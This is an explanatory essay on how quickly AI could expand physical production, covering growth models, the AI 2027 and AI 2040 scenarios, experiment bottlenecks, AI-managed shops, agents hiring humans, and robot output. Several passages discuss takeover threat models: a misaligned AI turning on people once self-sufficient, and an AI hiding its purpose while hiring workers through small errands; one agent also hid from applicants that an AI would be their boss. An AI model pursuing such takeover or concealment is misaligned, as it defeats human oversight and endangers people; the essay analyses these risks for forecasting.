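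A broad industry category can also hide a shortage of one product. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be such a bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but he said he had not looked into it in detail. A small share of costs is weak evidence that a product isn't a bottleneck, since the failure of a cheap rubber seal led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

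### Energy, raw materials and refusal

Most raw materials would hold growth back only slightly. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large cost increases matter little. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment for each ton. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

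Oil would run out much sooner, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining reserves. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them at that scale would cause catastrophic climate change. Binder calculates that switching to solar panels with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18. The solar estimate assumes four hours of battery storage, and he agrees with a reader that a reliable supply would need more. In the August article, he says doubling would take closer to two years than one.

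Governments could also refuse to allow an automated economy. Binder thinks this would be very hard to sustain, because a state or country that allowed one would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half. After two years, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, also gives competition as the reason restraint would be unstable.

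Competition makes a permanent, worldwide refusal unlikely, but a delay of some years is much more plausible. Binder treats such a delay as unimportant because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for forecasting a date, but a few extra years matter a great deal for estimating how much warning there would be after AGI arrives. The faster estimates in Binder's series also assume that AI eliminates all permitting and administrative delays, which are the delays governments control most directly.

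### The timings in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned similar ideas into two detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, follows a fictional company that reaches superintelligence in December 2027 in the version where nobody slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, says a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That leaves the AI a little over two years to become self-sufficient.

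Most of the early robots in the scenario come from converted factories. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes car factories, which already make similar parts, switching to making robots and creating a robot economy in months. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, assume that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as factories switched to war production in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess but are very uncertain about it. They also expect the young robot economy to grow faster by trading with the human one.

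Kokotajlo and Lifland support their growth rates by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than eight months. The comparison leaves out the steel mills, mines and power stations needed to make the cars. Binder's tables, which include them, give a longer doubling time.

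AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to limit AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. A footnote in the scenario puts world economic growth at about 200-fold during the 2030s, or a doubling about every 16 months.

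| Source | Starting point | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Robots double in about a year, then faster |
| Binder | Machines can do all work | Electricity doubles in four years and again in two, then output doubles about yearly |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in December 2027 | AI could survive without people as early as 2030 |
| *AI 2040* | A US–China deal limits AI and robots | World economy doubles about every 16 months in the 2030s |

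The scenarios are not independent evidence for the calculations. Kokotajlo's group chose its assumptions, and Forethought and Binder draw on some of the same earlier work. *AI 2027* is the fastest of the four, but it does not contradict Binder's slow start, because a robot workforce could be large enough to keep an AI running long before the national electricity supply had doubled.

*AI 2040* describes fast growth even under strict limits on robot production, and Binder's calculation does not include such limits. The growth in *AI 2040* therefore depends either on better technology than existed in 2017 or on counting GDP growth that Binder leaves out.

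The early boom could make an ordinary project slower. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. With AI doing the design work, the filtration plan takes about eight months, but waiting an extra two months for a building crew would make it ten. Some years later, robot crews working day and night might build four times as fast, in line with Binder's estimate for large factories. Construction would take about three weeks and the whole plan just under six months, mostly for approvals and tests.

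## Can experiments be skipped, simulated or run at once?

Even with robot crews doing the construction, the filtration plan takes almost six months, about half of it for testing. Yudkowsky and Soares think good enough reasoning would remove most of the testing, while Amodei and Benjamin Jones expect experiments to keep limiting progress. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 varies widely by field.

### Choosing better experiments

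AI research is the easiest field to measure because its experiments are mostly training runs on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight research problems to test how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. In a sample problem written for the test but not used in it, the AI model must select, from about five billion tokens of raw web text, the 500 million that will train the best small language model.

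The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate AI agent programs and runs it, and the model reads the report before proposing the next one. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The 24 human experts had the same budget and coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models had to beat the best of their attempts.

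Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, which is equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours of computing what the best person reached in 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between problems. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

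The experiments ran one at a time, so this gain shortens the sequence, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict better thinking would. The same gain would cut the filtration plant's three rounds of tests from three months to 1.3 months.

Physical tests may not allow a gain that large. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer could score reliably, typically in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, while the best experts first measured how much results varied between starting points and ignored any gain smaller than that.

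The benchmark also includes a small test of whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In one version, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It was 1.38 times as efficient as in its normal setup, though the margin of error includes no gain, and it cost 53% more.

If a model could predict an experiment's result, there would be no need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a crude guess, that the score would be the same as last time, and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap between the two by October 2030. Models already choose experiments better than the experts do, but they are still some years from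 being able to predict the results.

### Finding a pattern and learning what it does

In biology, AI has sped up searching much more than working out what the discoveries mean. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the first results from a biology laboratory the company set up in the spring. The laboratory's AI agents searched genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

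About 950 agents worked in parallel, so a search that may have used as much as 20,000 hours of running time, about ten years of office hours, took 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. An expert would need weeks or even months for this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA, much like the one that first drew attention to CRISPR, beside an odd enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria.

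In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report laboratory tests showing that the repeats are highly active while the virus infects its host, but they do not yet know what the system does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research, which he had shared with Claude, contains essentially the same finding. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations.

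In November the company reported that Claude had also shortened some of the laboratory work on vaults, hollow particles that occur in their thousands in animal cells. Claude helped choose 44 genes from bacteria and viruses that might produce vaults, and seven made vault-like particles when scientists put them into *E. coli*. Claude also helped the scientists cut the purification of vaults from three days to 90 minutes, according to the Russian article *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Claude built a model of a vault's structure from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks. Some of its other suggestions led to useless experiments.

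Scientists have known about vaults since 1986 but still do not know what they are for. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed about a dozen theories without confirming any, and that mice seem able to live without vaults. Faster experiments do not help much when nobody knows which experiment would give the answer. Better thinking might help find that experiment, but these projects do not yet provide evidence that it does.

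### Simulating before testing

Protein design is one of the best cases for simulation. Many drugs work by attaching tightly to a target in the body, and designers look for small proteins, called binders, that do the same. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports an experiment from August in which Claude models chose where on each target a binder should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates by computer.

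A laboratory made and tested the proteins only after that. Designs worked for 14 of 15 targets. In all, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) attached to their targets, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A few years earlier, success rates below 1% were common, and laboratories often had to screen thousands of designs for each target. One version of the experiment used a lot of computing, up to 12,500 H100 hours over a 48-hour session, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a binder had historically taken months per target.

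The simulations work well because scientists have spent decades measuring the shapes of proteins. A public database holds more than 200,000 of these shapes, and programs such as AlphaFold were trained on them.

The laboratory also ran tests together that would normally follow one another, measuring how the designs attached to the human, mouse and monkey versions of a target. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* says this made a follow-up study unnecessary, though Carterra sells the measuring instrument and has an interest in the claim. Adaptyv Bio, a laboratory that tested the designs, calls the results impressive but does not think they mean AI can cure diseases yet. A design that attaches to its target still has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and make a sick person better.

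### Laboratories run by AI and robots

When each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can save time by running each round faster. Robots can run experiments overnight, and software can choose the next ones as soon as the results arrive. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 are well documented.

Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois connected a robotic laboratory to AI models that suggest changes to an enzyme. The robots made and tested fewer than 500 variants of each of two enzymes. After four weeks, the best variant of one was 16 times as active as the original, and the best variant of the other was 26 times as active.

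In a much larger experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. People still had to prepare and load the chemicals.

| Case | Rounds | Experiments per round | Time | Result |
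|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois enzymes | 4 | Under 125 per enzyme | 4 weeks | 16 and 26 times as active |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 6 | About 6,000 | Two months for the three rounds that set the record | 40% cheaper protein |

Ginkgo's rounds were about 50 times larger than those in Illinois but no faster. In both cases the goal was a number that a machine could measure within days, and the options were variations on a known recipe. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots are still not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

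### A vaccine in eleven months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much time a well-funded project can save when nobody wants to wait. The dates are all from 2020.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | The main trial of 30,000 people begins |
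| 22 October | Recruitment ends |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first results, based on 95 infections |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use |

Designing the vaccine took two days and everything after that took 340, so an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the key protein in a useful shape.

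Moderna and the government saved a lot of time by overlapping steps that companies usually do in sequence. The second phase of trials began in May, while the first was still running, and the third began before the second had finished. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government covered much of the cost, which would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

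Other steps could not overlap. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. Even with instant recruitment and review, the main trial would have needed about three months, and it took less than five.

The trial also had to wait for people to catch the virus. The number of infections a trial records each month depends on how many people take part and how fast the disease is spreading, so a larger trial gets an answer sooner. Moderna planned its first analysis after 53 infections, but cases rose so quickly that autumn that the analysis included 95. Ninety of those were in the placebo group.

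Amodei thinks two months would have been enough to approve the vaccines. That was impossible under the 2020 rules, because the main trial alone needed three months. The FDA would have had to accept a safety check shorter than two months. It could have done so, because it chose that length based on a judgement about when side effects usually appear. It had less choice about the 28 days between doses, because testing a shorter gap would also have taken time.

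### AI-designed drugs in trials

Most drugs take much longer to develop than a vaccine in a pandemic. According to R&D World, the typical time is 10 to 15 years. As of August 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval, according to Enterprise DNA.

How close AI-designed drugs are to approval depends on what counts as AI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, came from a search that combined physical simulation with machine learning, and its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in the final phase of trials. Rentosertib is a clearer case of AI design, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in June 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in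 the placebo group. The trial was too small to show whether the drug slows the disease over several years.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety testing, a stage that usually takes several years. If the work before human trials normally takes five of the twelve years needed to develop a drug, eliminating it would still leave seven.

The first phase of trials usually tests safety in healthy people, so its length depends mainly on how quickly the body absorbs and clears the drug. Later phases test whether patients get better, so their length depends on how quickly the disease responds. The main measurement in the psoriasis trials came after 16 weeks. Trials for lung scarring often measure breathing over a year, and cancer trials often measure survival after one or three years (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015, *Batched bandit problems*).

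Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group tallied the clinical trial results of AI-discovered drugs through the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is roughly the usual rate. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that AI had become better at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones would help patients. If better thinking raised the phase 2 success rate, companies would run fewer failed trials, but each successful drug would still have to go through its own trials.

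A reliable early sign of success can shorten trials. For example, doctors can measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood within weeks, and regulators accept a lasting drop as evidence that a drug works. But researchers first needed years of patient records to show that the measure predicted who would become ill and die.

### When a few large rounds are enough

Doctors cannot wait for each patient's result before treating the next, so they treat trial patients in groups. Perchet and colleagues worked out how much this worsens the results when there are two treatments and nobody knows which is better. They measure the loss compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start. The loss depends on how many patients get the worse treatment and how much worse it is.

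In their plan, equal numbers of patients receive each treatment until the results show a clear winner, and everyone after that gets the winner. If there is still no clear winner before the last round, the treatment with the better average wins. With *T* patients and *M* rounds of the right sizes, the largest possible loss grows roughly in proportion to

*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*))).

The table gives this quantity for 10,000 patients. It leaves out constants and small corrections, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

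| Rounds | Power of *T* | Loss with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| A new decision after every patient | 1/2 | 100 |

Adding a second round brings most of the benefit, and five rounds do nearly as well as 10,000. Even with a million patients, four rounds would be about enough. Each round has to be larger than the last. In the three-round plan, the first round has about 190 patients, the second brings the total to about 2,700, and the third treats everyone else. Three equal rounds would do much worse, because the first would put more than 1,600 people on the worse treatment even if the difference was obvious.

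Adjusting an experiment less often saves a great deal of time when results are slow. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checked for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. Their plan would take a year and a half, while a standard method that adjusts more often could need 56 rounds and take 28 years.

Trials with only a few rounds do less well when one treatment is far better than the other. A trial that adjusted after every patient would soon switch everyone to the better treatment, while a trial in rounds has to finish the first round. Perchet and colleagues also designed a plan for this case. By their formula, a three-round trial using this plan with 10,000 patients could have about ten times the loss of the best fully sequential trial, and a five-round trial about four times. With about seven rounds, the losses would be close.

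Choosing between more than two options may take more rounds of testing, but extra equipment can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the filtration firm wants to find the highest of 1,000 pressure settings that a membrane can withstand, and each test takes a month. A membrane that fails at one pressure also fails at every higher one. With one test rig, the firm can halve the range each month and finish in ten months. With nine rigs, it can divide the range into ten parts each month and finish in three. It would need 31 rigs to finish in two months and 999 to finish in one, so each further month saved takes many more rigs.

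*Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) describes how later researchers extended the plans with few rounds to options that share known features, so that a result for one membrane also gives information about similar ones. But like the Latin square, these methods all need a list of options before the first round, so they help little with the chains of discoveries behind Amodei's estimate for biology. Jaffe and Sherburn make a similar distinction in computing, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning and a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

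### Estimating the time for a particular technology

These cases come from existing fields, but many of the largest claims about AI concern technologies that nobody has built. In July, Epoch AI proposed checking such claims by estimating how long a specified AI workforce would need to develop one particular technology. Its example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and launches them onward. Someone making the estimate might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100 chip.

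Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that it could double in size within weeks. He calculated that a solar-powered economy using existing production methods would take 17 or 18 months to double. Such estimates can therefore depend heavily on a design that exists only on paper.

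Researchers can also vary the assumptions, such as by making the AI a hundred times faster, to see which ones matter. Epoch AI argues that researchers do not need to predict how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they could not, the debate would then be about which further abilities would make the difference.

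The main weakness of this kind of reasoning, as Epoch AI accepts, is that it is better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky, for example, could not have used his equation to work out how many rockets would explode before one reached space. The estimate also depends on how many rounds must be done in sequence. In January 2020, someone could have listed most of the rounds needed for a COVID-19 vaccine, because the phases of a trial are standard, but nobody in 2005 could have done the same for driverless cars.

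## How soon could AI systems command enough workers and robots?

A driverless car needs people to build and repair it, and a vaccine trial needs nurses to give the injections. An AI system without a body needs people or robots to do such work. It can already pay people. Robots that could replace them are still few and can do only a narrow range of jobs, so at first an AI would depend mostly on human labour.

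### A shop and a café with AI managers

The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see where they fail. In early 2026 it leased a shop for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, hired contractors, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two of them.

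SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI running the store, failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend but got an employee to come in at the last minute. It had not told applicants up front that an AI would be their only boss. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu. Staff at Andon Labs helped with the permits and the lease, which legally required a human notary.

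Luna had more trouble managing people than hiring them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it responded only with warnings and extra training. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna recommended dismissal after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy, and that people at the company then fired the employee. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. The shop has customers but makes no profit.

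Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. When it needed a barista, its agent, Mona, posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Mona did badly at buying supplies. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that in its first months the agent spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and it missed the bakery's ordering deadline so often that staff had to buy pastries at a supermarket. Mona cut back its orders after Andon Labs switched it from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

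Newer models do better at this kind of work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. Anthropic later gave the Claude agent that ran its office shop newer models and better tools, and the shop became more successful. Luna and Mona both started on models that are now well behind the best, so an agent opening a shop today would probably make fewer mistakes. But Andon Labs formally employs all the workers, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary. The trials are therefore much better evidence of how well an AI can manage people on behalf of a company than of how well it could do so alone.

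### Errands for strangers

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, comes closer to letting an AI hire people on its own. An AI agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when the work is finished. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups and describes tasks such as checking whether a shop's address exists.

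Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. About a third came through channels built for software, although a person could have posted any of these. The median pay was $25 per worker. The jobs had room for 12,049 workers and attracted 50,953 applications, more than four per place, but only 295 places had a worker. (The study once gives 295 as the number of jobs filled, but its table of job statuses rules that out.) Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 listed no worker.

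Workers were plentiful, but few got any work. One of the researchers did a small task and sent in proof, but never received a reply or any money. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. These were the site's first weeks, and some listings were jokes. Over 90% of the jobs allowed remote work, so the site was not yet giving AI agents much ability to act in the physical world.

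*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects, while responsibility for the result is spread along a chain of instructions. Workers on the site RentAHuman cannot reliably tell who is at the top of that chain, because 300 of the 303 listings described the employer as human. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about a sixth of the listings to involve abuse, such as fraud. Seven simple screening rules would have caught these listings with one false alarm, but the site had no such rules.

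### What limits hiring

Money limits how many workers an AI system can hire. At the $40,000 a year that Forethought assumes for an American manual worker, a thousand workers would cost $40 million a year, before rent and materials. Luna's entire budget would pay for two and a half workers for a year. A more capable AI could probably earn far more from writing software than Luna did from selling candles, so this limit should weaken as models improve.

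Even an AI with money would find it hard to gain trust, because landlords, banks and licensing officials want a person they can hold responsible. In Sweden almost every business step requires BankID, an electronic identity tied to a citizen's personal number, which Mona could not obtain. Workers also want to know that somebody will pay them. An AI that works openly for a firm can rely on the firm's reputation and human managers.

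An AI that had to hide its purpose could not recruit openly, and every employee, supplier and inspector would see part of the project. Dividing the work into small errands would reveal less to each person, but it would only suit tasks that strangers can do without knowing what they are for. Installing and adjusting a complicated machine, by contrast, usually requires people who understand it and stay with it for weeks.

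Finally, skilled workers may all be busy. The United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). An AI could outbid other employers, but that would delay someone else's project without increasing the number of skilled workers. Training new workers takes time, even if an AI instructs them through an earpiece.

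For the filtration plant, an agent like Luna could advertise for pipefitters on the day the approvals came through. The crew would still work at human speed, taking about three months to build the plant, or two if the firm could find and afford extra crews.

### How fast factories could build robots

In April, Epoch AI estimated how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The estimate starts from what the world's factories made in 2025.

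| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Output of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from a tiny base. Most buyers want them for research or marketing because they cannot yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies already use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell basic four-legged models for about $1,600.

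To estimate what a surge in demand would do, Epoch AI looked at how fast output grew before and after past shocks. A growth factor of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
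| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI uses ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. At these ratios, output of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. In the war cases, governments could redirect whole industries, which companies cannot do. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than tanks.

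Robot output cannot rise far above the present trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. A comparable plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car factories, as Ford did at its Louisville plant in eight to ten months. The difference between China and the West suggests that much of the Western delay is not physically necessary, so a good enough planner might avoid it by building elsewhere.

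Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The floor space is a guess based partly on one humanoid factory's target of 10,000 robots a year, which Epoch AI cuts by 40%. That factory currently makes 500 at most. The guess is more believable because car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as it assumes for robots.

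Parts limit humanoid production more than floor space does. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each main joint of a humanoid needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. A basic humanoid needs about six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses, or roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. The real limit is lower because other machines also use these gears. Robots with more dexterous hands would need perhaps three times as many reducers.

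Manufacturers can expand reducer production, which does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. Chinese companies are already investing heavily in it. Epoch AI expects output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and thinks a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

Assuming the surge came at the end of 2027 and humanoid output had by then reached 200,000 a year, Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Epoch AI's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits, because manufacturers can start making them in small workshops.

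If output of humanoid robots grew steadily from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million a year, factories would have built between 4.5 and 7.5 million by the end of 2030. That estimate is probably too high, because firms would spend much of 2028 building the factories.

Epoch AI assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. It leaves out robots that help build more robots, which it expects to matter only after the first few waves of production. Production would grow faster than Epoch AI estimates if an AI managed the expansion better than people or if robots could staff the new factories. The first year would change least, because new gear-cutting machines take time to make regardless of who orders them. Binder's model of a fully automated economy reaches 20 million robots in about four years, but it starts with machines that can already do all the work.

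### What robots could do in late 2026

In November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time on working production lines, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robot's maker said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the models, and performance dropped very little when the robot moved into the factory.

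At a 96% success rate, one attempt in 25 fails and somebody has to fix it. Rivière and Denain found that robots already working in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. The Mercedes-Benz pilot also covered only one task, which engineers had prepared the robot for. It did not test whether the robot could learn a new job in an unfamiliar workshop, which Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to wider use.

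DeepMind's previous model, from July, had uneven skills. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it picked things up from the floor 46% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. DeepMind says the new model succeeds 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. Even at double the previous success rate, it would fail to screw in a bulb more than a quarter of the time.

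General language models can also control robots without special training. Artificial Analysis gave nine of them a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice runs for each task. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. All nine models could steer the robot around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

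A separate program kept the robot balanced, and the simulation could not show whether a real robot would overheat, wear out or slip. Real settings often produce surprises. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, one company describes a robot that could walk on almost any floor until a thick textured carpet tripped it up.

Speed is another weakness. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In a test where real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright, better control software cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four and raised successes from five in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

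Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people on most tasks. A robot that is four times slower than a person and runs 20 hours a day does five hours of human work, less than one eight-hour shift. Forethought estimates that a robot could pay for itself in five months, assuming it produces about six times as much as a worker. That output is nearly ten times what a typical robot produces today. Some specialised robots are much faster, such as an Amazon robot that picks goods from shelves at close to human speed.

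### When AI could do without people

The question of workers and robots matters most for what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair their own power supply, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also cause its own shutdown.

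In early 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it existing within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but they are still uncommon. He cannot say exactly why, but suspects that reliability, repairs and low profits all played a part. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The technology now works, but the company still needs years to build enough cars and win approval in enough cities.

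Cotra draws a different lesson from driverless cars, whose hardware was good enough long before their software was. She suspects that humanoid robots are also held back more by software than by hardware. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful almost immediately, and Epoch AI's production estimates would start to apply.

The answer depends a lot on robot hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while an advanced five-fingered robot hand can hold four kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 94 sensors in one of the robot hands it mentions. Lee thinks picking something up without crushing it is much harder for robots than dancing because they lack a human sense of touch.

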